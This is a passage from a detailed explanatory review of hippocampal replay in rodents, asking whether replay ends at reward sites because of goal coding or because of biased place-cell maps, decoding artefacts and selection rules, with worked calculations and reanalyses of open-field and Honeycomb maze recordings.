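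The theory predicts that a cell will gain a place field at the location being replayed when it fired. Testing this is difficult because the decoder normally uses the cell's own place field to infer the replayed path. Bakermans and colleagues therefore decoded each path again for every participating cell, leaving that cell out, and noted where the path was when the cell fired. They subtracted the cell's firing-rate map before the replay from its map afterwards, then averaged the change within 8 cm of that location.

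Bakermans and colleagues did this for replays that occurred at Home and extended into the arena, and for replays that occurred elsewhere and stayed at least 30 cm from Home. With replays from Home, firing rose at the spot where the cell had fired. It didn't rise with the other replays, even after the researchers matched the two groups for time in the session. The rise was still present more than 50 cm from Home, so it wasn't simply a build-up of activity around the well.

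A rise like this can appear even if replay causes nothing. Suppose a cell gains a 10 Hz field ten minutes into a session, for an unrelated reason, and also fires when later replays reach that location. For a replay at minute 40, the "before" map averages ten minutes at zero with thirty minutes at 10 Hz, giving 7.5 Hz if the rat visits the location at a steady rate. The "after" map gives 10 Hz. Firing seems to have risen by 2.5 Hz at the replayed location, even though the field formed half an hour before the replay.

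The evidence therefore comes from comparing replays from Home with the other replays. Matching the two groups for time helps, but they still differed in which parts of the arena the paths covered and in what the rat had just done. The analysis used thousands of cell-and-replay pairs, but they came from only four rats, and many pairs share the same cell and nearly the same maps. Bakermans and colleagues couldn't alter the replays, so the result is a correlation.

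These replays also began at Home rather than ending there. The replays that Pfeiffer and Foster found ending at Home began elsewhere, and neither of the two groups included them. The reanalysis suggests that replay may change the map along a path, but it doesn't suggest that replaying paths that end at Home increases firing there.

Reward may also distort the map in a less obvious way. Bakermans and colleagues looked for cells whose fields kept the same distance and direction from Home when the Home well moved. On the second day, such a cell should gain a field at that position relative to the new Home and lose the one at the same position relative to the old Home. They couldn't follow individual cells from one day to the next, so they looked for this pattern in the changes within the second day. Across 651 cells, the changes tended to match the prediction, and the cells that matched it best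 had fired more often in replay at the places where their maps changed.

If this is right, replay could encode the location of Home across the whole map without adding any place fields at Home itself. The number of fields at the well would be normal, but the map would still be biased by the goal. It would resemble the second map that Pfeiffer suggested, which records how each place relates to an important location.

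The theory isn't specific to reward. Bakermans and colleagues also used recordings from a four-room maze in which some doors locked without warning. Cells that fired outside their place fields while the animal sat at a locked door were more likely to gain new fields. The recordings had too few cells to decode a path, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Silencing cells during ripples

To establish cause, experimenters have to interfere with the firing and see whether the map changes. The cheeseboard experimenters did this with five mice. The board had 177 wells, three of which held water each day. Whenever the equipment detected a ripple while a mouse was at a baited well, a 60-millisecond pulse of light silenced a small group of CA1 cells, mostly during the second half of the ripple. As a control, the experimenters silenced other cells 100 to 300 milliseconds after a ripple began. They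 then compared each cell's firing-rate map before and after learning.

| Place cells | Number | Mean correlation between the two maps | Fields that moved completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the light | 283 | 0.56 | 30% |
| Silenced after a delay | 81 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Silenced during ripples | 167 | 0.49 | 45% |

The average loss of stability is modest, but the delayed control makes it hard to attribute the loss to the light itself. Cells silenced during ripples at the goals were more likely to lose their old place fields. Their fields moved, but the cells kept firing and remained place cells. The effect is more impressive because most ripples occurred without the light. In the sessions where the experimenters counted ripples, 86 per cent occurred in the start box. When visible cues marked the wells, silencing cells during ripples didn't affect stability.

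This is causal evidence that activity during ripples affects the map, but not that it biases the map towards reward. The mice's place fields were not concentrated at the goals, and cells that fired at the goals were no more likely to change than cells that fired elsewhere. Ripples at reward sites seem to have helped maintain the whole map. Replay could even make a map more balanced, if learning during movement favours fields near reward and ripples then preserve the others.

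The light also silenced cells during ripples regardless of whether a ripple contained a path to a goal, a path away from it or no recognizable path. To test whether replay that ends at a reward adds to the firing there, an experiment would have to interrupt only those replays.

### What a correction for the map removes

Correcting for a map that replay has already changed could hide part of a real goal effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 36 equal regions and the map is even, so that about 2.8 per cent of paths would end in each region without a goal signal. A goal signal then raises the share at Home to 15 per cent, an effect of 12.2 percentage points, and these replays gradually triple the number of place fields there. A researcher who uses the later map will expect 3 out of every 38 paths, or 7.9 per cent, to end at Home without a goal. The researcher will therefore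 attribute only 7.1 percentage points to the goal, about two-fifths less than its real effect.

But if the number of fields had tripled for another reason and the extra fields were drawing replay to Home, omitting the correction would attribute the map's effect to the goal. Either history could produce the same endpoint counts and final map.

While the rats on the cheeseboard rested after learning, the share of ripples that represented a particular well correlated with how often the rat later visited it (r = 0.62). When the experimenters adjusted for the share of place cells at the goals, the correlation fell to 0.50. Part of this drop may reflect an uneven map that ripples did not help produce, but part may reflect the effect of ripples earlier in the day on the map, which the adjustment would wrongly remove.

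A map from before the animal learned the goal is a safer baseline in one respect, because replays of that goal can't yet have shaped it. The cheeseboard task includes such a map, from the test session before learning. But this earlier map misses any distortion that learning produces without replay, so correcting with it may overstate the goal's effect on replay, whereas correcting with the later map may understate it. If an effect survives correction with the later map, the direction of causation matters less, but if it survives only with the earlier map, its interpretation depends on what changed the map.

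If researchers treat reward cells as ordinary place cells, they will subtract the cells' activity as map bias, even though it could be the signal that marks the goal. It would be more informative to identify reward cells by moving the reward, leave them out of the map estimate, and check whether they fire as replayed paths end. This would take much larger recordings than those used in 2013, since a recording of that size would include perhaps one to eleven reward cells.

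## How could replay end at rewards without representing a goal, and how would an analysis detect it?

A map can become uneven around a reward without being uneven enough to explain where replay ends. The unevenness needed depends on how replay moves through the map, and some small calculations that don't include a goal give a rough estimate of it.

### How many extra cells would it take?

In the simplest version of the biased-sampling account, the endpoint is like a ticket drawn from a hat. Take Pfeiffer and Foster's arena of 36 wells, give each ordinary well one ticket and give the Home well *w* tickets. The chance that a path ends at Home is

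P(Home) = w / (w + 35)

With an even map, w = 1, and one path in 36 (2.8 per cent) ends at Home. If Home has twice as many place fields as any other well, and the number of fields sets the number of tickets, then w = 2 and the share is 2/37, or 5.4 per cent. Turning the formula round gives the weight needed to produce any share *p*:

w = 35p / (1 − p)

For a tenth of paths to end at Home, w must be about 3.9, so Home would need nearly four times as many fields as an ordinary well. That is a larger increase than the one on the cheeseboard, where the share of CA1 cells with fields at the day's wells rose from 9 to 20 per cent, multiplying the odds of a field there by about 2.5. With a weight of 2.5, only 6.7 per cent of paths would end at Home.

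The weak point is the assumption that replay is twice as likely to end at a place with twice as many place fields. If cells compete, so that replay usually ends at the place with the most fields, a modest surplus of fields at the reward could have a much larger effect.

### Familiar approaches

The hat also leaves out the path a replay takes to Home. What the rat has learned about the places along that path can matter more than what it has learned about Home.

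Suppose five places lie in a row, with the rat at one end and the reward at the other. A replay starts at the rat's end and takes four steps. From the first place it can only go forward, and from each of the next three it is equally likely to go forward or back. It reaches the reward only if every step is forward, so the chance is 1 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose extra cells at the reward double the weight of the last step. At the fourth place, the odds of going forward become two to one, and the chance of reaching the reward rises to 1 × ½ × ½ × ⅔, or 16.7 per cent. If instead the rat has run the whole approach many times, and every forward step after the first has double weight, the chance is 1 × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔, or 29.6 per cent.

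Extra cells at the reward affect only one choice, which the replay makes when it is already next door. Familiarity with the approach affects every choice along the way, and because the probabilities multiply, small advantages build up. The gap widens as the path gets longer:

| Choices on the way to the reward | No bias | Last step doubled | Every choice doubled | Gain from doubling every choice |
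|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 2.4 times |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 5.6 times |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.13% | 1.7% | 17.8 times |

Doubling the weight of the last step multiplies the chance of reaching Home by 4/3, however long the path is. So a control for the number of place fields at Home, or the time spent there, can show nothing unusual even when a learned bias along the paths leading there has a large effect.

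The example strengthens only forward steps, but Pfeiffer points to evidence from Mishra and colleagues that connections within CA3 strengthen equally in both directions, whichever cell fired first. This helps explain reverse replay. But if running a path strengthens every link on it by the same amount in both directions, the odds of stepping forward or back stay even at each place, and replay doesn't drift towards the reward. For the odds to be two to one in favour of the reward at every step, each link would have to be twice as strong as the one before it, in the ratio 1, 2, 4, 8.

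Converging routes could produce a similar gradient. If a rat returns to Home from all over an arena, its runs crowd together as they approach, and the number crossing a given spot is roughly inversely proportional to its distance from Home. If the four links in the example are weighted by the inverse of their distance from the reward (3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 steps, measured from the middle of each link), the chance of reaching the reward is 27.3 per cent, nearly as high as before. Pfeiffer and Foster's task had this pattern of returns. A rat that runs back and forth on a track crosses every link equally often, so the same mechanism would create no gradient there.

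### Does replay wander?

The replay in these examples is a random walk, in which each step depends on the current position and not on any destination. In *Hippocampal Reactivation of Random Trajectories Resembling Brownian Diffusion*, Stella, Baracskay and colleagues (2019) found replay that looks much like this. Four rats foraged randomly for food pellets in a familiar circular arena, 1.2 metres across, so they had no fixed goal or habitual route. The researchers then recorded replay while the rats rested in a separate box.

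For every pair of positions in a replayed path, Stella and colleagues compared the distance between them with the time between them. The relationship takes the form

distance ∝ timeᵅ

A path that moves in a straight line at a steady speed has an exponent α of 1, so it gets twice as far in twice the time. A random walk has an exponent of 0.5 and takes four times as long to get twice as far. The replays had exponents close to 0.5. When Stella and colleagues shuffled the order of the positions within each path, the distance hardly grew with time, so the result wasn't just decoding noise. The rats' own movements didn't fit a random walk, so the replays weren't copies of those movements either.

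This is good evidence that the hippocampus can generate paths across a map without a destination, as the biased-sampling account requires. But these rats were resting outside the arena and had nowhere in particular to go. In *Memories of movement are replayed randomly during sleep*, the announcement of the result from his institute, ISTA, Stella said he wanted to know how an intention would affect the randomness.

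On a track, the picture is different. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* models replay as a steady drift at speed λ plus random jitter of size σ, so that the average squared distance after time *t* is

(λt)² + σ²t

Without drift, only the second term remains and the path is a random walk. In recordings from four rats on a 1.8-metre track, the average exponent was 0.89 for awake replay and 0.75 for replay in later sleep, compared with 0.49 for simulated random walks. The replay averages include only events already classified as moving. The average across all sleep ripples was 0.57, close to a random walk, but it included events that stayed in one place or jumped about as well as those that moved steadily.

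Drift in a replay path isn't evidence of a goal, because fatigue in the cells that have just fired can make the path run straight. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* describes a network model in which changing the strength of this fatigue alone produces either wandering or much straighter replay. It also reports that paths spread faster in awake replay than in later sleep replay after the same memory task. The difference between Stella and colleagues' wandering replays and the straighter ones that others have recorded in awake rats may therefore be due as much to sleep as to the lack of a goal.

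If fatigue kept replay from ever turning back in the five-place example, replay would reach the reward every time, even without a learned bias. In an open arena, replay would still have several ways forward at each step, and the effect of a learned preference among them would still compound.

### An algorithm based on experience

Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, turn biased sampling into a full algorithm. Their simulated animal moves around a grid of squares and stores each move as an "experience", which records the square it left, the move, any reward and the square it reached. After the model replays one experience, eₜ, it gives every stored experience *e* a rating:

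R(e | eₜ) = C(e) × D(e | eₜ) × [1 − I(e)]

*C* is the strength of the experience. It goes up by one each time the animal makes that move. A reward adds a further amount to the rewarded move and smaller amounts to similar moves nearby. *D* is similarity, which is high when an animal moving at random from one square would soon reach the other, so squares on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart. *I* is inhibition, which keeps replay from going straight back to where it has just been. It starts at 1 for all moves from the square just replayed and shrinks by a tenth at each later step.

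The model then picks the next experience at random, with odds proportional to e^(9R) − 1. If two experiences are equally similar to the last one and free of inhibition, but one has twice the strength, their ratings can be scaled to 1 and 0.5. The odds are then about 8,100 to 89, so the model picks the stronger experience 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under the proportional draw in the first example. If the hippocampus works anything like this, the weight of 3.9 calculated earlier is far too high, and a small surplus of cells or experience might be enough.

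Awake replay starts at the animal's position, and it stops after a set number of steps or when every rating is close to zero. Nothing in the procedure represents where the animal is trying to go. Replay trains the animal's value estimates, but in the version Diekmann and Cheng used to study reward, those estimates do not affect what the animal replays next.

The effect of reward was tested in 100 trials with a fixed reward site, in an open field and in a T-maze. When a reward added as much strength as a visit, replay mostly covered the path to the reward. When it added ten times as much, replay concentrated on the reward site and covered the path much less. This happened at the ends of trials and in simulated sleep.

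In Diekmann and Cheng's simulations, replay did not noticeably over-represent the reward at the start of trials, when the animal was away from it, because those replays stayed mostly around the starting square. This condition matters most because Pfeiffer and Foster's central result concerned replays that began away from Home. Diekmann and Cheng also mapped how often replay visited each square, not where it ended. Their simulations show that a model without a goal can over-represent a reward in replay, but they don't reproduce the cluster of endpoints in the open field.

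A moving reward is also a problem for the model, because rewards and visits can only add to a site's strength. If a reward counts ten times as much as a visit, 20 rewarded visits to one site give it a strength of about 220, and five to a new site give about 55. The old site would keep attracting replay long after the animal had stopped going there. Some form of forgetting could fix this, and its speed would then determine how fast the endpoints could move.

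In another simulation, Diekmann and Cheng shocked the simulated animal in the half of a track where it had previously spent most of its time. Replay kept running into the shock zone afterwards because the animal had so much experience of that half. The place where replay ends is therefore not necessarily a goal.

### A memory model in which reward speeds learning

In *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) draw on memory research to build a model of replay that represents no goal. The model maintains a "context", a blend of experiences weighted towards the most recent. As the animal moves, the model links each place to the current context, in both directions. During replay, one place brings back its context, which makes another place likely to be reactivated, and that place then adds its own context to the blend. Neighbouring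 places have similar contexts, so replay tends to move between neighbours. The model never repeats a place within a replay event.

At each step, the event has a 10 per cent chance of ending, whether or not it is at a reward site. It also ends if something unrelated to the task comes up.

In this model, reward only speeds up learning at the place where it occurs. The links between that place and its context become stronger, but learning about the places leading up to it is no faster than usual. This is close to the example in which only the last step had extra weight, but not identical, because the context at the reward still contains traces of the places before it, and each of those gains a stronger link to the reward.

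That was enough to reproduce some well-known effects. When one arm of a simulated T-maze ended in a reward, sleep replay included the end of that arm more often than the end of the other. Changing the size of a reward changed the number of backward replays but not forward ones, as in rats, because backward replays start at the reward, where the animal is resting. Zhou and colleagues used the same settings for every simulation, which makes the agreement more impressive, though they aimed to match only the general pattern of each result, not its size. In these simulations the reward always came last in a sequence, so the reward site was also the end of the path.

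In this model, repeating a path strengthens its links, so replays of it get longer and more orderly. But the model also makes well-practised places less likely to start a replay, to stop the best-learned memories from crowding out the rest. Zhou and colleagues point to rats whose replay became rarer but longer over eight sessions of the same task. How often an animal has run a path could therefore be a poor predictor of how often it replays that path, even if the biased-sampling account is correct.

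A striking event with no reward could help separate the context model from the goal-coding account. In the model, learning speeds up for anything salient, so such an event should attract replay much as a reward does. If an experimenter put something startling but useless at one well and milk at another, the context model predicts extra replay of both wells, whereas the goal-coding account predicts that endpoints should cluster only at the well with milk.

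Neither model was tested on the Home-well task in these papers, so it is still unclear whether either would produce enough paths to Home from all over an arena, and fewer when the rat was about to go elsewhere.

### How extra cells affect decoding

An uneven map can bias the decoder as well as the brain, producing decoded endpoints at Home that the brain never represented.

Suppose an experimenter records ten cells with fields at Home and five in each of the other 35 regions, 185 in all. Each cell fires at 10 spikes per second in its own region and 1 elsewhere. If the last window of an event contains only one stray spike from a random cell, the chance that the cell belongs to Home is 10/185, or 5.4 per cent, twice the chance for any other region. If it does, the decoder will give Home as the most probable position. Home has the same chance in the hat with w = 2, but here no replay has gone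 to Home. Pfeiffer and Foster's rule that the last window must contain at least two spikes makes this error less likely, because two stray spikes will seldom both come from Home cells.

The decoding formula also includes a correction that works against Home. Home has more cells, so its expected total firing rate is higher (275 spikes per second, against 230 elsewhere), and a window with few spikes counts as evidence that the position is somewhere else. If a 20-millisecond window contains one spike from a Home cell and one from a cell in region A, the formula makes A about 2.5 times as likely as Home.

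This correction is the right size only if cells fire at the same rate in replay as in running. Replay often has more activity in a short window than running does. If the cells fired five times as fast in replay, the odds in favour of A should be about 90 to 1, and a decoder that uses the running rates would badly underestimate the evidence against Home.

A simple precaution is to decode with the same number of cells for every place. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues did something similar in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (2024), where they used only cells with stable fields on both of two tracks to judge which track an event represented. In an open arena, an analyst could discard Home cells at random until Home had no more than any other region, decode again and repeat this many times. If the cluster of endpoints disappeared, much of it was probably an artefact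 of decoding. If it survived, replay probably does end at Home unusually often, but a biased map could still be the cause, because the cells left out of the analysis are still active in the rat's brain and could affect replay.

### How selection changes the endpoints

Analysts keep only some of the bursts they record, and the rules for keeping them can favour certain endpoints. Pfeiffer and Foster, for instance, limited the jumps between steps and required a minimum length.

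Extra cells make decoding more precise, so a path through a part of the map with many cells is more likely to look smooth. Suppose that each step has a 99 per cent chance of passing the jump test near Home and a 95 per cent chance elsewhere. A ten-step path with its last five steps near Home has a 74 per cent chance of passing at every step, compared with 60 per cent for a path that stays away from Home. If one path in 36 ends at Home, the share among the paths that pass will be 3.4 per cent instead of 2.8. This effect alone is unlikely to create a large cluster, but it adds to the others.

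The rule about length can also make replay look more directed than it is. In the unbiased five-place example, an eighth of the walks end at the reward, half end in the middle and the rest finish back at the start. If an analyst keeps only walks that finish at least two places from the start, a fifth of those end at the reward, because the rule removes the walks that finish back at the start. Standard replay scores can have a related effect. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* found that these scores do not separate speed from quality, and fast events tend to pass even when they are less coherent.

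To find out which selection rules help, Takigawa and colleagues used recordings from five rats on two new tracks. They used the order of the spikes to decide which track an event replayed, then ignored the order and tested whether the cells' overall activity fitted that track better than the other. False detections should do no better than chance on this second test.

Requiring strong ripples made a large difference for replay during rest after the session, where events with weak ripples barely distinguished the two tracks. For awake replay on the track, even events with weak ripples distinguished them better than chance, so a strict ripple threshold may discard real replays. If ripples are stronger in some situations than in others, for instance just after a drink, the threshold would also change the mix of situations in the sample, which could affect where the sampled replays end.

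Takigawa and colleagues compared methods for detecting replay after adjusting them to let through the same proportion of false events. A single shuffle test with a jump limit found fewer events and separated the tracks less well than two or more shuffle tests. The researchers concluded that a stricter significance level is better than a jump limit. Because they used narrow tracks, their conclusion may not fully apply to the open arena.

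An analysis could avoid some of this by not sorting events into replay and non-replay. *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns* reports that the data don't divide cleanly, and that even human scorers disagreed. It recommends scoring each burst by how well it fits a model learned from the bursts themselves. An endpoint count could weight each burst by such a score, so the result wouldn't depend on a cut-off.

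### What the usual shuffles test

The shuffles that analysts use to screen out false replays mostly don't test for a biased map.

| What the analyst shuffles | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the time windows | The activity within each window, and so the places it represents | Whether those places come in an orderly sequence |
| Which cell has which place field | Each cell's spikes, and the full set of fields, including any surplus at Home | Whether the sequence depends on the cells' real fields |
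| The position of each field, by a random amount | Each cell's spikes and the shape of its field, but not the surplus at Home | Whether the sequence depends on how the fields line up |
| The decoded positions, by swapping in ones from other events | How often replay represents each place overall | Whether a sequence could arise from a general bias towards some places |

These tests can give different results on the same data. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* applied the shuffles in the first three rows to sleep recorded before rats had been on a track. The apparent sequences were significantly longer than chance when compared with data in which the time windows were shuffled, but not when the cells were shuffled or the fields moved. The cells' activity was coordinated before the rats had seen the track, but the evidence that it traced paths along the track depended on the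 shuffle. Takigawa and colleagues also found shuffling time windows the weakest of four methods. They estimated false detections by scrambling the cells' identities, and 7.5 per cent of the scrambled awake events passed as replay even with two shuffle tests at the usual 5 per cent level.

Swapping the identities of the cells can miss a biased map, although it looks like the best candidate for detecting one because it preserves the surplus of fields at Home. Analysts normally apply the swap to one event at a time, so a real replay that ends at Home because of extra cells or strong connections will pass the test.

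The shuffle in the last row comes closest to addressing bias. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience*, a study of replay and a midbrain region involved in reward, uses it to check that a bias towards particular places can't explain its replayed paths. But the shuffle has two problems as a control for endpoints. If a goal signal makes replay represent Home more often, the pool of positions already contains that effect, so the shuffle controls for it along with the bias. The shuffle also breaks up the paths, so it can't show where they would tend to lead if each step followed familiar connections.

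Van der Meer, Kemere and Diba (2020), in *Progress and issues in second-order analysis of hippocampal replay*, distinguish first-order from second-order analyses. A first-order analysis tests whether the cells that fire, or the order in which they fire, differ from chance. A second-order analysis compares the content of replay across places, times or conditions, as when testing whether replay ends at Home more often than at other wells. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* warns that second-order comparisons can go wrong because an animal has had more experience of one track than of another. In the Home-well task, the rat has always had more experience of returning to Home than to other wells.

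### A null model with a learned map

A null model predicts what would happen if the effect under test didn't exist. For replay endpoints, the usual null is an even map in which all wells are alike. Pfeiffer and Foster's outlier test in effect used this null.

The choice of null model can decide whether the same replay endpoints seem to need an explanation. Suppose that 10 of 100 independent replays end at Home. If the map is even, the expected number is 2.8, and ten or more would occur by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. If a sampling model, given the same map and experience but no goal, predicts 8 per cent, ten or more would occur in 28 per cent of experiments.

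A better analysis would build such a sampling model from the rat's own data. It would start each simulated replay where a real one started and move it through the measured map, weighting steps by the fields at each place and by how often the rat had run that way. It would stop each replay after a realistic time, regardless of where Home was. It would then generate spikes from the recorded cells along each simulated path and process them with the same decoder and selection rules as the real data. If the method itself tends to produce endpoints at Home, the model's prediction would then include that bias too.

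If every connection strength in a model can be adjusted to match the real replays, the model will reproduce any cluster, including one that a goal signal created. To avoid this, the analyst could fix the connections in advance from the rat's runs, or fit the model to replays from moments when Home wasn't the goal and then test it on replays from moments when Home was the goal. In the second case, if both sets of replays came from the same part of a session, the model would have to predict the difference between them from starting positions and recent movements alone.

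Even then, one failed model wouldn't rule out biased sampling, because experimenters can't see the connections and have to guess the rule that turns them into steps. The choice of rule matters a lot, since doubling a weight raised the odds to two to one in the hat example and to more than 90 to one in Diekmann and Cheng's algorithm. If replay ended at Home more often than either kind of rule would produce, with and without fatigue, that would be much stronger evidence for a goal than if it only ended there more often than an even map would produce.

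## Does replay favour the goal when the map does not?

Replay favoured the goal in two sets of recordings, although researchers found no significant crowding of place fields or extra firing there. One set came from the open-field task that Pfeiffer and Foster used, and the other from a maze that kept rats from running straight to the goal.

### How even was the open-field map?

In his 2022 reanalysis of the open-field recordings, Pfeiffer added up the firing of all the recorded cells while the rat moved through the area around each well. The total averaged 196.1 ± 36.9 spikes per second at the Home well and 185.4 ± 5.7 at the others. The difference of about 6 per cent was not statistically significant (p > 0.7).

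The eight sessions provided only eight Home wells, so the Home figure is uncertain, which limits what this result can rule out. If the ± values are standard errors, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the data fit anything from about 40 per cent less firing at Home to about 50 per cent more. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the number of recorded cells, which ranged from 80 to 263 per session, because more cells mean more spikes at every well. Dividing each Home well's total by the average for the other wells in the same session would remove that variation and make the test more precise.

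The field counts are similarly inconclusive. Of the 1,188 excitatory cells, 44 fired most strongly in the Home region. An even split over the 36 wells, ignoring any differences in region size, would give 33, so Home had a third more than its share. If each cell had an independent one-in-36 chance of peaking at Home, 44 or more would do so about 4 per cent of the time. But the eight wells next to Home had 235 cells between them, fewer than the 264 expected from an even split, so fields weren't concentrated in that part of the arena. Pfeiffer used the 44 cells to check whether fields at Home were larger or more informative than fields elsewhere, and found no significant difference. He didn't report a test of whether 44 was more than chance would predict.

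Home could therefore have more fields than other wells even if the excess isn't statistically significant. If the chance of a path ending at a well is proportional to the well's number of fields, a surplus of a third raises the share of paths ending at Home only from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent. But under the much steeper rule in Diekmann and Cheng's algorithm, a third more strength would make Home about ten times as likely to come next as an otherwise equal well.

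The reanalysis gives better evidence about change during a session. As the rats learned where Home was, place cells' firing rates within their fields rose and then levelled off. The rise was similar in cells with fields at Home, next to Home and far away. The map also stayed much the same whether the rat was heading for Home or searching for a Random well. Almost all the cells (1,172 of 1,188) had place fields in both conditions, and a decoder built from either set of fields located the rat equally well. A switch between two maps is therefore unlikely to explain why replay differs between trips to Home and other trips.

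### When Home appears in replay

Pfeiffer and Foster had averaged replay over whole sessions, so they couldn't say when it began to represent Home more strongly than other wells. Pfeiffer analysed replay trial by trial, measuring how strongly each one represented every well along its path except the well where the rat was sitting. Replays that occurred at Home therefore added nothing to Home's score, which made an effect harder to find. Because each trial contained few replays, he averaged over four trials at a time.

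The rats' routes to Home stopped improving at about trial 6. Replay contained almost no representation of Home in trials 1 to 4, but this representation rose suddenly at trials 7 and 8 and stayed high, whether or not the rat was facing Home. Replay represented the previous Random well prominently in the first few trials and less later, but never significantly more than the other wells.

Extra place cells do not easily explain this timing. Firing rose across the whole map, while replay shifted towards one well. If there had been extra fields at Home from the start, replay should have favoured Home from the start.

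The timing also fits poorly with a simple goal-coding account. By trial 6 the rats were taking efficient routes to Home, so they presumably had it as a goal. If a represented goal were enough to determine where replay ends, Home should have appeared in replay while the rats were learning to find it. A delay makes more sense if the connections leading to Home strengthen only over several returns. Pfeiffer himself suggests that changes in connections, perhaps in CA3 or the neighbouring region CA2, are necessary to organize replay into paths. However, averaging over four trials blurs the onset by a trial or two in either direction, so the order of events around trials 6 and 7 is uncertain.

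In ripples that didn't contain a smooth path, Home appeared within the first few trials and then faded as it emerged in smooth replay. Pfeiffer interprets this as activity that jumped to Home without passing through the places in between. If he is right, the hippocampus could reactivate the destination before it could generate a route there. That would support the idea that something other than the connections along the route selects Home. It could also mean that a few rewards had made the cells that fire at Home easier to reactivate.

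But some of the ripples without a smooth path may have contained ordinary paths that were too short to count as replay. An event needed at least 15 consecutive decoding windows (90 milliseconds) and had to cover more than 40 cm. A smooth path to Home would have failed if it lasted 80 milliseconds, or if it covered 35 cm from a neighbouring well. The 2013 analysis required only ten windows, or 65 milliseconds. The length of ripples and the share that qualified as replay didn't change significantly with learning, so a general shift from short to long events can't explain the result. Repeating the analysis with a lower minimum would show whether the early events were really jumps.

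Pfeiffer also found that rats returned to Home sooner after ripples that represented it. The evidence is thin:

| Trials | Ripples that represented Home | Ripples that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10 | 27 |
| 8–11 | 16 | 56 |

The difference in return times was significant in trials 1 to 4 but not in trials 8 to 11. However, the early and late differences did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.07). Pooling the early trials could by itself produce a difference in return times, because the rats were getting faster as Home was becoming more common in ripples.

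### Replay on the Honeycomb maze

In an open arena, a rat usually turns towards its goal and runs, so the goal, the rat's movement and its head all point in nearly the same direction. The Honeycomb maze separates these directions. It is about two metres across and has 61 hexagonal platforms, each of which can move up and down. The rat waits on a raised platform until two adjacent platforms rise, steps onto one of them, and waits again. At least one of the two brings it closer to an unmarked goal, but often neither lies in the goal's direction. While it waits, the rat turns and looks in all directions.

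In *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, Ormond and O'Keefe (2022) recorded CA1 cells in five rats on this maze. Yu and colleagues reanalyzed the recordings and found 537 replays that occurred while a rat was nearly still and at least 50 cm from the goal. For each replay, they drew an arrow from the average decoded position in its first half to that in its second. The arrows pointed towards the goal more than chance would predict (p < 0.0001). Their direction was unrelated to the direction of the rat's head (p = 0.50), so the rats weren't just replaying whatever lay in front of them.

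When Yu and colleagues pooled the cells' firing-rate maps, they found no over-representation of the goal. This seems to conflict with Ormond and O'Keefe's own analysis of recordings from the same rats, which found that one group of cells, those tuned to a particular direction, had place fields clustered around the original goal. Both findings could be true, because pooling dilutes an excess that exists only in some cells. If 31 per cent of cells had 50 per cent more fields at the goal and the rest had no excess, the excess in the pooled map would be only about 16 per cent. The findings could also differ because Yu and colleagues averaged firing rates, whereas Ormond and O'Keefe located the centres of fields.

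The shape of the maze is another difficulty, because a replay that begins near the edge can only go inwards, and the goal is usually inwards too. Suppose a rat sits at the edge, the goal is at the centre, and replay sets off in every inward direction equally often. An analyst can measure how closely the directions agree by treating each as an arrow of length one and taking the length of the average arrow, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are spread evenly around a circle. Here it would be 0.64, and the average arrow would point straight at the goal, although the goal had no influence. Yu and colleagues compared the replay directions with chance and with head direction, but they describe no comparison with the directions of other platforms. The open-field experiment was stronger in this respect because it compared Home with 35 other wells.

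Yu and colleagues also don't list a shuffle test for individual replays among their selection rules, so some of the 537 events may not have been real paths. Converging routes could have biased the connections here too, because most of the rats' choices brought them closer to the goal and every completed trial ended there, even though they rarely travelled straight to it.

The recordings include a change of goal, which would test several of these alternatives at once. The rats completed 13 trials to the first goal. They then had easy trials in which both available platforms always led towards a new goal, mixed with unrewarded trips to the old one. Four of the rats learned the new location and completed 13 ordinary trials to it.

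After the switch, theta sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test on four rats). Yu and colleagues report no such test for replay. They identified about 4.6 suitable replays per trial before the switch, so if the rate stayed the same, the 52 trials afterwards should contain roughly 240. That may be enough to tell whether replay followed the new goal, stayed with the old one or changed gradually. So far, the replay bias shown on the Honeycomb maze is towards a place that was both the current goal and the only site of reward in the task.

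### Opposite conclusions about theta sweeps

Yu and colleagues propose that goal-directed theta sweeps build the paths that replay later follows. If so, their explanation should also apply to the open-field recordings, which provide the best evidence that replay ends at the goal. But two analyses of those recordings gave conflicting results about where the sweeps pointed.

Pfeiffer found that replays followed the rat's direction of movement, even when Home lay in another direction. Yu and colleagues found that during trips to Home, replays followed the direction of Home more closely than the direction of movement (p = 0.003 across eight sessions). Pfeiffer and Yu and colleagues selected very different data for their analyses.

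| | Pfeiffer | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the task | Trials 8–11, with no stated limit to trips to Home | Trips to Home |
| Distance from Home | Within 25 cm | Any |
| Direction of movement | 30–180° away from Home | Any |
| Minimum speed | 10 cm per second | 5 cm per second |
| Source of the theta rhythm | Voltage at one electrode | Combined firing of the cells |
| Part of each cycle | A fixed half | The longest stretch moving away from the rat, at least half a cycle |
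| Measure | How far the sweep advanced in each direction | How closely the sweep directions agreed with each direction |

When a rat runs straight to Home, a sweep that points ahead of it could reflect either its movement or the goal, so Pfeiffer restricted his analysis to separate the two. He used only theta cycles recorded within 25 cm of Home because the sweeps were short, averaging about 8 cm. That left 1,162 cycles. Yu and colleagues identified about 85,000 sweeps across both parts of the task.

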